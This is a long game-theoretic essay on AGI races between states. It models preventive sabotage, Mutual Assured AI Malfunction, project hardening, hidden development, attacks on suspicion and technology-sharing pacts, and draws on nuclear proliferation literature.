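An option that nobody uses can therefore change the equilibrium. Nobody strikes when K is 5 or when K is 2, but the leader goes fast at 5 and slow at 2, because at 2 the laggard would strike if the leader went fast. The laggard's payoff rises from 0 to 4 as a result. Someone who left strikes out of the model because they never happen would predict the wrong pace when K is 2. Subtracting the expected loss from war would not correct the mistake, because the chance of a strike in equilibrium is zero and so the expected loss is zero too.

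The laggard must be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose K is 5 and the laggard announces that it will strike any fast project. If the leader believes this and goes slow, neither player gains by changing its own choice alone, so the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. But the laggard is bluffing, since it would get −1 from striking and 0 from holding back. Game theorists exclude such bluffs by requiring every planned move to be the player's best choice if the time came to make it. They call this requirement subgame perfection, and the table is based on it.

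Some papers lower the payoff of racing to reflect possible sabotage, without making sabotage a move that players can choose. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which two restrained states get 3 each, a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0, and two racers get 2 each. They reduce the lone racer's payoff to 3, partly because rivals might steal its models or attack its project, and reduce the payoff of mutual racing to 1 each. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

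This result is weaker than it sounds, because any doubt about the rival gives a state reason to race. With these payoffs, a state gets 3 from either racing or restraint if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. This is plausible, but modelling it requires a game in which one state sees the other's pace and responds, rather than a matrix in which both choose at once.

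### When strikes are too cheap

When K is 0.5, the leader goes fast and the laggard strikes, with expected payoffs of 5.5 for the leader and 3.5 for the laggard. Both would prefer a slow pace without a strike, which gives them 6 and 4. The leader won't slow down because the laggard can't commit to not striking a slow project, since striking would give it 4.3 instead of 4. A smaller penalty for striking can therefore harm the laggard. If K falls from 1 to 0.5, the laggard's payoff falls from 4 to 3.5.

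The result depends on what the leader does after a failed strike. The game assumes the leader keeps its chosen pace. If the leader could speed up instead, a failed strike against a slow project would leave the laggard with −K, and striking would be worth only 4 − K. The laggard would then never strike a slow project, whatever the value of K, and the leader would go slow whenever K was below 4, so no strike would ever occur. A state that has just survived an attack seems at least as likely to speed up as to carry on slowly, so the game may exaggerate the danger of a low K.

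The model also gives the leader only two speeds. Suppose instead that the leader can choose any pace, and each pace divides the same total of 10 between the two sides. The laggard holds back if its share is at least 5 − 1.25K. When K is 2, the leader needs to leave the laggard only 2.5 and keeps 7.5. When K is 0.5, the leader slows down further than before, leaving the laggard about 4.4, and again avoids a strike. The leader prefers to go fast and be attacked only when K is below about 0.44.

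### Root's sequence of games

Defecting means damaging the other country's project in the opening game of Root's later RAND paper, rather than speeding up one's own as in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. The United States and China each choose once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma and its equilibrium is mutual sabotage. As in the range above where an attacker loses little by striking, the players carry out their attacks instead of only threatening them.

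Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough on the way to AGI might produce), repeated play, and preemptive strikes. He finds that each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. In his final extension, both countries also face cumulative dangers, which could make cooperation possible.

Some invented payoffs (not Root's) show how such a sequence can work. Suppose two states get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if they sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each state therefore gets 1 more by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

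Now suppose that a project that escapes sabotage has a 10% chance of producing a wonder weapon, worth 10 to its owner and −10 to the rival. If both states cooperate, the expected gains and losses cancel out. If one sabotages alone, only its own project can produce the weapon, so the payoffs become 6 and 0. The advantage of sabotage doubles to 2, even though the weapon will probably never be built.

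Root's result for repetition is surprising because repeated play usually helps cooperation. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, and each state cooperates until the other sabotages it, then sabotages in every later round. Continued cooperation gives each state an expected total of 20. A state that sabotages first gets 6 in that round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 14, so both cooperate.

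One reason repetition can fail to sustain cooperation is that the game may end soon. If each round has only a 40% chance of leading to another, cooperating is worth about 6.7 and breaking cooperation about 7.3. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a repeated game of this general kind, in which states comply, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives. The threat of punishment also weakens in that game as AGI seems closer, because less time remains for it.

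An early advantage may also last. If a state that sabotages alone once can then keep the payoffs at 6 and 0, breaking the agreement is worth 30 in the 80% case, well above the 20 from keeping it. A longer future then makes cheating more attractive, because the state can enjoy its lead for more rounds.

A preemptive strike can create such a lasting advantage directly. Suppose a successful strike gives the attacker 6 in every round, and a failed one leads to mutual sabotage forever. In the 80% case, these outcomes are worth 30 and 10 in total. Striking then beats cooperation if its chance of success is above one half, and this threshold is the same however long the game is likely to last. Patience protects cooperation from ordinary sabotage because the victim can retaliate, but a successful strike removes that ability.

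Shared danger has the opposite effect if conflict causes it. A large enough shared loss turns the game into a stag hunt, as the loss from conflict that fell on both states did in the earlier matrices. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) go further than Root and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough in the other's restraint.

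RAND's repeated game suggests that the fear of being harmed in a resulting catastrophe partly deters a state from cheating, but that detection is needed to stop a state that aims to reach AGI first.

Sabotage might, however, reduce the shared danger by stopping a reckless project. Suppose that in the game of the leader and the laggard, a fast project also gives each side an expected loss of 2 from accidents unless a strike stops it. The laggard now gets −2 if it does nothing and 3.6 − K if it strikes, so it strikes a fast project if K is below 5.6, where before K had to be below 4. The shared danger, which supports cooperation in Root's last game, makes the threat of a strike more credible here.

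### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a model

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, makes the best-known argument that states can restrain each other in this way. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a motive to do so because the state could dominate them if it kept control of its AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

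Tan argues that deterrence fails in an AGI race because the winner would dominate its rival so completely that the rival could not retaliate. MAIM avoids this problem by threatening an attack before the race is won, rather than retaliation afterward as in nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, therefore describe the sabotage as preventive, even though MAIM is named after a theory of retaliation.

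In terms of the strike game, MAIM is the claim that states are in the middle range, where the threat slows the leader and nobody has to carry it out. If q is the chance that a strike succeeds, three conditions define that range:

- K is below 5q, so the laggard would strike a fast project.
- K is above q, so it would leave a slow one alone.
- K is above 4 − 5q, so the leader prefers going slow to going fast and being attacked.

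Most of the argument for MAIM concerns the first condition. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Hendrycks and his co-authors think that sabotage, or the threat of it, costs much less and is less likely to fail than a state's other ways of protecting itself, such as investing massively in a race. That makes the threat more credible. But very cheap sabotage may violate the second condition by leading rivals to attack slow projects as well. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, but a laggard that can tell them apart still needs a reason to spare the slower project.

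States probably have more than one kind of attack available, so a mixed outcome is possible. Suppose the laggard can choose between a minor attack (each side loses 0.2, with a 30% chance of success) and a major one (each side loses 2, with an 80% chance of success). Against a fast project, the major attack is worth 2 to the laggard and the minor one 1.3. Against a slow project, the minor attack is worth 4.1, slightly more than the 4 it gets from holding back, and the major one is worth 2.8. The leader gets 4 if it goes fast and 5.5 if it goes slow, so it goes slow and tolerates minor sabotage, while the major attack remains a threat. Evidence of minor sabotage between rivals would not, then, show that deterrence had failed.

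*Superintelligence Strategy* makes its case in words, so anyone who wants to solve MAIM as a game has to fill several gaps.

| Part of the game | What MAIM supplies | What the modeller has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Players | rival states, each able to sabotage the others | how many there are, and whether their chances of success differ |
| Leader's move | a bid for dominance, or restraint | the pace at which development becomes a bid |
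| Laggard's move | sabotage, with open attack as a last resort | the cost and chance of success of each option |
| Payoff from losing | domination, or a disaster for everyone | how bad this is compared with a failed strike |
| After a strike | a risk of escalation | how long the delay lasts, and whether the leader rebuilds or retaliates |
| Beliefs | each state expects its rivals to act | what each state can see, and how sure it is |

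The answer depends heavily on the payoff from losing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could become decisive if the leader pulls away quickly once AI automates AI research, then interferes with its rivals' projects. That would justify giving the laggard a payoff of 0. If a fast pace instead gave the leader 7 and the laggard 3, the laggard would strike a fast project only if K were below 1.6, and the middle range would run from 0.8 to 1.6 instead of 0.8 to 4. A rival that doubts AI can be decisive is therefore a less convincing threat, even if it has a high chance of sabotaging the project.

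The simple game leaves out the possibility that the leader could strike too. MAIM is supposed to be mutual, but a state that is far ahead in building AI may also be better at sabotage. The laggard's costs, K, would then include the loss of its own project. The higher K could make its threat less credible just when the leader's advantage was growing.

Deterrence also depends on what the leader believes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the main states must already believe in MAIM for it to work. Suppose K is 2, so the laggard would strike a fast project, but the leader thinks it might back down. Going fast is worth 10 to the leader if the laggard backs down and 4 if it strikes. The leader therefore goes fast if it thinks the laggard's chance of backing down is above one third, and the laggard strikes. Both sides then suffer a war that would not have happened, with the same payoffs,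 if the leader had believed the threat. Judging whether governments would believe such threats requires evidence about real losses and capabilities, which the game takes as given.

### Hardening the project or finishing first

So far the strike's chance of success has been fixed, but the leader might lower it by protecting its project, which critics of MAIM call hardening. The effect depends on K, the cost of a strike. When K is 1, improving protection changes the equilibrium twice.

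| Chance that a strike succeeds | Outcome when K is 1 | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 60% | slow pace, no strike | 6 | 4 |
| 20% to 60% | fast pace, strike | 6 to 8 | 0 to 2 |
| below 20% | fast pace, no strike | 10 | 0 |

If hardening reduces the chance of success from 80% to 50%, the leader expects 6.5 instead of 6 and the laggard 1.5 instead of 4. The leader now prefers to go fast and accept the attack, and the laggard still prefers to attack. Moderate protection therefore leads to a strike that weaker or stronger protection would prevent. If K is 2 or more, no level of protection leads to a strike, and the leader switches directly from slow to fast as protection improves.

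Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if hardening makes frontier projects very resistant to sabotage, rivals will be able to threaten only open military attack. That would raise K. In the original game, a rise from 2 to 5 would mean the threat was no longer credible. With the expected harm from accidents at 2, as in the earlier example, the laggard would still be willing to strike, so the leader would still go slow. But each side would now lose 5 instead of 2 if a strike were launched by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state that wrongly believes a particular data centre is training its rival's most advanced system.

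Hurrying, like hardening, lowers the strike's chance of success. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the prospect of sabotage to slow projects down, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a critic who had earlier written about MAIM with two RAND colleagues, argues that it probably won't, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could block the attack. If a hurried project in the game has a 50% chance of being finished before the strike arrives, the strike's overall chance of success falls from 80% to 40%. At a K of 1, the leader then expects 7 from hurrying, more than the 6 it gets from going slow. When the strike's chance of success is 40% or lower, no value of K makes the leader slow down, because either the leader prefers to risk the strike or the laggard prefers not to launch one.

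Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against trying to escape mutual vulnerability. They say that a crash programme to build superintelligence relies on rivals accepting lasting domination, or a disaster, without acting to prevent it. If rivals see the attempt, they can attack before it succeeds. The same applies to hardening, since protection takes time to build.

Adding a construction period to the game shows when this reply works. Suppose the leader starts to harden its project, and no strike can succeed once the work is finished. The leader will then go fast and leave the laggard with 0. If the laggard sees the work begin and a strike would still have an 80% chance of success, striking at once is worth 4 − K. The laggard therefore strikes if K is below 4, as it would against a fast project. The leader would then get 6 − K from starting to harden and 6 from going slow, so it leaves the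 project vulnerable.

The reply is weaker if the leader can build protection quickly or start with the parts that matter most. If a strike during construction has only a 50% chance of success and K is 1, the leader expects 6.5 from hardening, so it hardens even though it will be attacked. For the reply to work, the laggard must also notice the construction in time and recognise its purpose. Data centres need ordinary security against thieves, so a leader with no plan to dominate anyone might begin work that looks the same.

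Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the acceptable range of security could be narrow, because security must be strong enough to keep powerful AI from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the project. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Of their four scenarios for AI development, they rate the one based on threats of sabotage as having a high risk of war but only a moderate risk of losing control of AI. The risk of war is zero in the middle range of the strike game, so the high rating makes sense only if states might leave that range or misjudge whether they are in it.

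The states could leave that range without anyone deciding to harden. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large data centres to become less necessary as algorithms and hardware improve and training is spread over many sites. A successful strike would then delay the leader less, or would be harder to carry out. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress for a time but probably not stop it permanently. If K is 1 and the chance of success falls gradually, the states would pass through the interval in which strikes happen before the chance became low enough for strikes to stop.

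In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military power. Their aim is to avoid strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Such protection is a sensible precaution if strikes are likely whatever the leader does, but it could let the leader speed up if MAIM is what has been holding it back.

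But resilience can also support stability. Protecting the leader's project lowers the chance that a strike succeeds. Protecting the laggard against the leader's future weapons makes losing the race less bad, as when the laggard gets 3 from a fast pace instead of 0. When K is 2, the laggard then no longer strikes a fast project, so the leader can go fast and get 7 while the laggard gets 3, without a war. Resilience could therefore make an attack more or less attractive, depending on which state adopts it.

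The simple game leaves out the risk of accidents from hurrying, which is familiar from the races between laboratories. Suppose a hurried project that escapes the strike has a 20% chance of a disaster that gives both sides a payoff of zero, before subtracting the cost of the strike. The project's expected value to the leader then falls from 10 to 8. With a strike that succeeds 40% of the time and a K of 1, hurrying is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 − 1, or 5.8, slightly less than the 6 from going slow. The threat again deters the leader from hurrying, but only because the leader recognises the danger. A leader that put the chance of disaster at 10% would still hurry, because it would expect a payoff of 6.4.

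## Modelling what the laggard can see, and when it must decide

The strike game so far rests on two assumptions, that the laggard sees the leader's pace before deciding whether to strike and that the leader then keeps to that pace. If either assumption fails, the threat of a strike may no longer slow the leader, in which case the laggard strikes.

### A hidden pace and a late change of pace

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but the laggard has to decide without seeing the pace. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first, and K is again each side's loss from a strike.

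| | Laggard holds back | Laggard strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes fast | 10, 0 | 6 − K, 4 − K |
| Leader goes slow | 6, 4 | 5.2 − K, 4.8 − K |

Going fast gives the leader more whatever the laggard does, so it goes fast. The laggard expects this and strikes whenever K is below 4. When K is 2, the leader gets 4 and the laggard gets 2. They got 6 and 4 when the laggard could see the leader's pace, because only then could the leader avoid a strike by slowing down.

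The same thing happens if the laggard can see the pace but the leader can speed up after the chance to strike has passed. A leader that was not attacked then goes fast, because 10 is more than 6, and so does one that survived a failed attack. Whatever pace the laggard saw at first, holding back is worth 0 to it and striking is worth 4 − K. It therefore attacks even a slow project, because it expects the leader to speed up later.

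If the leader speeds up, the laggard may notice and strike before the leader finishes. When K is 2, speeding up is worth 4 to the leader if the laggard strikes in time and 10 if it doesn't. The leader stays slow only if the laggard's chance of reacting in time is at least two-thirds. If the chance is lower, the laggard strikes at the start, while it is sure it still can.

### Attacking on suspicion

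Political scientists first studied this problem in the context of nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, rather than from economic growth that no rival could deter. In their model, one state decides whether to invest, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the investment may go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late for the rival to stop it. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

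The strike game can show when this happens. Suppose half of leaders are cautious and always go slow, while the other half are ambitious and choose whichever pace gives them the higher payoff. The laggard cannot tell them apart. It has some chance of finding proof in time that a project is fast, and it never finds such proof when the project is slow. When K is 2, the laggard gains 2 by striking a fast project and loses 1.2 by striking a slow one. Without proof, it therefore strikes if it thinks the project is more than 37.5% likely to be fast.

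| Chance of finding proof | Ambitious leader | Laggard without proof | Chance of a strike | Chance that a fast project escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 40% | goes fast | strikes | 100% | 0% |
| 40% to 67% | goes fast | holds back | 20% to 33% | 30% to 17% |
| above 67% | goes slow | holds back | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, half of the strikes hit slow projects. A cautious leader then expects 3.2 instead of 6, so it has a strong reason to let others check its pace if it can do so safely. Strikes on slow projects stop once better intelligence raises the chance of finding proof above 40%. But between 40% and 67%, further improvement leads to more strikes, because the laggard catches more of the leaders still willing to take the risk.

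A laggard that loses little by striking needs less evidence to strike. If K falls from 2 to 1, it strikes without proof once it thinks the project is more than about 6% likely to be fast.

Real intelligence gathering also produces false alarms. Suppose that 80% of fast projects and 10% of slow ones set off an alarm. Complete restraint is then impossible, because if no leader ever went fast, the laggard would dismiss every alarm as false, and an ambitious leader could safely go fast. In equilibrium, ambitious leaders go fast about one time in seven, the laggard acts on most alarms but not all, and strikes occur about 13% of the time. Five in eight strikes hit a slow project.

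Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the causes of the Iraq War. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. The war is an example of an attack on suspicion, but it has many proposed causes, so it is weak evidence that hidden investment was the decisive one.

### Waiting until the weapon is almost ready

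Debs and Monteiro explain why a state might attack without proof, and Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study when it would do so. One state can invest in a nuclear weapons programme, and the other watches its efforts and progress over time through imperfect intelligence. The two can bargain, but without a deal the watching state attacks only when the weapon seems imminent. Because chance determines when the programme advances and when the watcher finds out, the weapon may arrive as a surprise, or the watcher may attack a programme less advanced than it believes.

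Bas and Coe prove in their appendix that once the weapon exists, the watcher offers its rival exactly what the rival would get by fighting, and the rival accepts, so there is no war. For example, if the watcher's chance of winning is now 0.5 and fighting would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.1, the watcher keeps 0.6 and the rival gets 0.4. The watcher may have lost a great deal, but a war at the new odds would leave it even worse off, so any attack has to come before the weapon is ready.

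The laggard may gain by waiting because some programmes fail on their own. Suppose a leader's project has a 30% chance of stalling, which would leave the laggard with a payoff of 4. Otherwise the project enters a final stage, after which the leader gets everything. With K at 2 and a strike success rate of 80%, an early strike gives the laggard an expected payoff of 2.24. If the laggard has an 80% chance of detecting the final stage in time, waiting gives it 2.32, so it waits. The project then stalls 30% of the time, the laggard strikes 56% of the time, and the leader finishes by surprise 14% of the time.

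If the laggard has only a 50% chance of detecting the final stage, waiting is worth 1.9, so it strikes early, even though three in ten of the projects it attacks would have failed anyway. It also strikes early if the project becomes harder to hit. If a strike in the final stage would succeed only 60% of the time, waiting is worth at most 1.9, even if the laggard is certain to detect that stage.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating. Bas and Coe cite a study of the attack. Striking this early is consistent with a state doubting that it will have a good opportunity later, but it doesn't show how close Iraq was to a weapon.

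Measures against such programmes may discourage one state from seeking weapons but encourage another, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the article. Its examples include better intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack. A government would therefore have to judge each policy by its effect on each possible rival. In the strike game with cautious and ambitious leaders, better intelligence could spare a cautious leader an attack but give an ambitious one a chance to escape.

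Watchers may also be unsure how far power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models where states know the shift in advance. This is a reason to expect fewer preventive wars than the worked cases suggest. The result is less reassuring for AI if a small lead could suddenly become decisive, because past capabilities would then be a poor guide.

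### What has to change for AI

A nuclear test reveals that a state has the bomb, but a developer of advanced AI could keep its best system internal, giving rivals no comparable event to detect. A formal model of the AI race therefore has to allow the laggard to be unsure whether the race is already over. Suppose the laggard thinks there is an even chance that a fast project has already finished, in which case a strike cannot succeed. Striking is then worth 2 − K instead of 4 − K, so the laggard strikes only if K is below 2. A leader might exploit this uncertainty by hinting that it has already finished, whereas a nuclear state could prove it with a test.

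The nuclear models also have a clear threshold, since a state either has the weapon or doesn't. The advantage from AI may grow gradually, and states may disagree about when it becomes dangerous. When the leader could choose any pace in the earlier version, it left the laggard exactly 2.5 when K was 2, just enough to prevent a strike. If the laggard might misjudge its own share by 0.5, the leader would have to leave it 3 to be safe. A leader that did not allow for this error could provoke an attack while believing it had left enough.

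The third difference is that the watcher in an AI race is also building, which can make it less willing to attack. If a laggard has a 20% chance of overtaking a fast leader and winning the full 10, holding back is worth 2 instead of 0, and it strikes only if K is below 2.4. But the leader must also watch the laggard, and may attack if the laggard seems about to overtake it. Each state has a reason to hide its progress, either to avoid an attack or to finish first. A model with one builder and one watcher would leave out wars that the leader starts.

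### Deploying first instead of attacking

A state that fears losing may also deploy its own system before it is safe. Tan models this kind of preemption. V is the value of an AGI that works safely, and π is the probability that it does. If it doesn't, each player loses D. The leader, here the first to deploy, also pays an investment cost, I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
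- follower: −(1 − π)D

If π is 0.8, D is 20 and I is 1, the follower's expected payoff is −4 and the leader's is 0.8V − 5. Deploying first is then better than following if V is above 1.25, but its expected payoff is positive only if V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a V of 5, for example, the leader expects to lose 1, but it deploys because it would expect to lose 4 if its rival deployed first.

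Since the expected disaster loss is the same for both players and cancels out, doubling D to 40 leaves the lower limit of the region at 1.25 but raises the upper limit to 11.25. The region therefore widens as the disaster gets worse. (Tan's formal statement subtracts the limits in the wrong order, but the algebra supports this conclusion.)

The comparison leaves out a third possibility, that neither player deploys. Both would then get 0, which is better than −1. As long as V stays at 5, a player that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too. Deployment in the suicide region therefore depends both on the payoffs and on each player expecting the other to deploy.

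Each player's beliefs about the other's safety also matter. If a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe but its rival's only 70%, it expects −6 from following instead of −4, so it gains 2 more from going first. This extra gain, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", grows with D. Two players could both rush because each thinks itself the more careful, although at least one of them must be wrong.

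Tan suggests two ways to delay deployment. A penalty on unsafe deployment would fall only on the leader, so it would not cancel out. Sharing the prize would reduce the disadvantage of following. With a D of 20, either a penalty of 40 or guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the prize would raise the deployment threshold to 11.25, the point at which deployment benefits the two players jointly.

### Giving Tan's follower a way to attack

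Tan argues that nuclear deterrence does not carry over to this race, because waiting gives no protection from the disaster and the follower could not retaliate. The claim that the follower could not retaliate rests on an assumption about the winner's power, which may be wrong.

Suppose that after a safe deployment, the follower has a 25% chance of inflicting a loss of 20 on the leader. The deployment threshold then rises from 1.25 to 6.25, which is what it would be without a rival. Retaliation works like Tan's penalty because it falls on the leader alone. But it deters the leader only if the leader believes the follower would carry it out, and by then the follower might gain nothing from doing so.

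An attack before deployment avoids that problem. Let V be 10 and keep the other values as before, so that the leader expects 3 from deploying. The follower can see the preparations, and a strike has an 80% chance of stopping them and leaving both sides at 0, before subtracting K. If the strike fails, the leader deploys. Both sides lose K in either case. The follower expects −4 from doing nothing and −0.8 − K from striking, so it strikes if K is below 3.2. If the leader goes ahead despite this threat, it expects 0.6 − K, so it prefers to wait if K is above 0.6. When K is between 0.6 and 3.2, the threat prevents a deployment that the leader would otherwise have chosen.

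The size of the disaster now affects whether the follower strikes. If D doubles to 40, the follower is willing to strike whenever K is below 6.4, because it has more to lose by letting the leader deploy. Tan's result that a worse disaster has no deterrent effect therefore depends on the follower having no way to interfere.

This protection disappears if the leader can prepare in secret. The leader then does better by going ahead with the unsafe deployment whether or not the follower strikes, and the follower strikes whenever K is below 3.2. With D at 20 and K at 2, the leader's expected payoff is −1.4 and the follower's is −2.8, though both would get 0 if they waited. This is the hidden-pace problem again, except that the leader hides preparations for an unsafe deployment instead of a fast pace.

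Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when it can confirm that the rival is nowhere near deployment. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unready system in self-defence, which Tan calls a "breakout". With V at 10, D at 20 and K at 2, a breakout is better for the laggard than following only if its own system is at least 57% likely to be safe. At 50%, the payoffs are −6 for a breakout, −4 for following and −2.8 for striking. A laggard with a very unsafe system would therefore strike if it could, so monitoring near the end could lead to an attack instead of a breakout.

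### How fast the news must travel

Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms in which slow news can keep both racing forever. In their example with two rational firms, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay in news is more than 15 units of time. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop.

Distrust complicates this. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and might stop. With an average delay of 2.5 units of time, there is still an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. If the delay falls to 1, this equilibrium disappears and all the others end in disaster, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when the delay is below about 0.56.

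If a firm in this model could attack, a rival that never stops would no longer make disaster certain. In units of a firm's current rate of profit, racing forever is worth about 1.2, stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.7, and a safe stop by both firms is worth 10. Stopping while launching a strike with an 80% chance of halting the rival for good would be worth about 8.1 − K, where K is the strike's cost to the firm. That is better than racing unless K is above about 7. Very low trust would then lead to an attack instead of an endless race. Since both firms would have the same motive, each might also hurry to strike first.

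A rival's ability to attack also changes what a firm gains from secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that has raced unseen keeps its lead after its rival finds out, because the rival can respond only by racing too. If the rival could instead destroy that lead with a strike, secrecy would be worth much less, unless it lasted until the leader had finished or had made its project too hard to hit.

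Faster discovery can still support restraint when the laggard can attack, but only if the laggard finds out before the project is finished. In the game with cautious and ambitious leaders, an ambitious leader stays slow when the laggard has at least a two-thirds chance of finding proof in time. If discovery and completion each have a constant chance of happening each month, the average delay before discovery must be no more than half the average length of a fast project. For a project that takes 12 months on average, the limit is 6 months, including the time needed to prepare the strike. If the average delay for that project is more than 18 months, the laggard attacks without waiting for proof.

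Faster AI research can therefore make an unchanged intelligence service inadequate. With an average delay of 5 months, the laggard has a 71% chance of discovering a 12-month project in time, so an ambitious leader stays slow. If faster research cuts the project to 6 months, the chance falls to 55%, and the ambitious leader goes fast. The laggard then strikes in 27% of cases, and in another 23% the leader finishes before the laggard finds out.

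## Adding agreements and assurances that could prevent the strike

A leader that fears a strike can slow down, hide its project or protect it. It can also offer the laggard something in return for peace, but the laggard has to believe the leader will keep its promise. In the worked example of preventive war, a permanent 30% share for the laggard would have suited both sides, but the leader could have taken it back once its power had grown. An offer is more believable if the laggard stays strong enough to punish a broken promise, or if breaking the promise would leave the leader worse off than keeping it.

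### Sharing technology instead of paying

In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft marked preliminary, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares knowledge as its side of the bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In each period of their model, two states decide whether to do research, which costs 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states. If only one state has a discovery, it gets the full benefit, and if both have it, they split the benefit. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. In every period after that, the winner gains something and the loser loses something. At the end of each period, the state that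 is ahead can give the other some of its knowledge.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does research, the pact ends for good and the race resumes. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gains technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both face fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

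Cash works less well because the leader keeps its new discoveries and the gap grows. Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was ten discoveries behind. At that point the leader can stop paying without restarting the race. When the laggard is nine behind, it expects the payments to end soon, so it prefers to race while it still has a chance. A leader that expects this stops paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, back to the first payment. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

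Cash can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments then last long enough to satisfy the laggard. Stafford and Trager find cases where cash works and sharing does not. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, because it avoids a power shift at least until the final breakthrough.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

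In one of the draft's examples, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI 10% of the time. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If both states raced, a laggard would win about 35% of the time from one discovery behind, 24% from two behind, and 17% from three behind.

With these values, the pact works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three ahead is safe enough to keep its discoveries and accept a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If losing reduces a side's payoff by only 1 per period, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would accept it at any distance, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to agree. Higher stakes can therefore make this pact easier to reach.

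The effect depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out even without a pact. If they are worth a lot, the leader prefers to keep them no matter how far behind the laggard is.

The pact can survive imperfect monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but making full use of the results would expose it, as would an accident. It may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or damaging. In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. This pact can collapse even if nobody cheats, because a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from a broken promise. In each extension, only one state can hide its actions, so neither shows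 that the pact would survive if both could cheat unseen.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft covered only stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within ten years. The final text of 1968 promised these states access to civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues used the same treaty as an example of laggards that were too far behind to race, but on Stafford and Trager's account some laggards were close enough to bargain.

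The evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain worked is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found civilian nuclear help made states more likely to seek weapons, though one study also found that joining the treaty made states less likely to seek them. Security guarantees gave some states another reason to join. The nuclear powers already had their weapons in 1968, whereas under an AI pact the laggard would have to accept a defeat it might still prevent.

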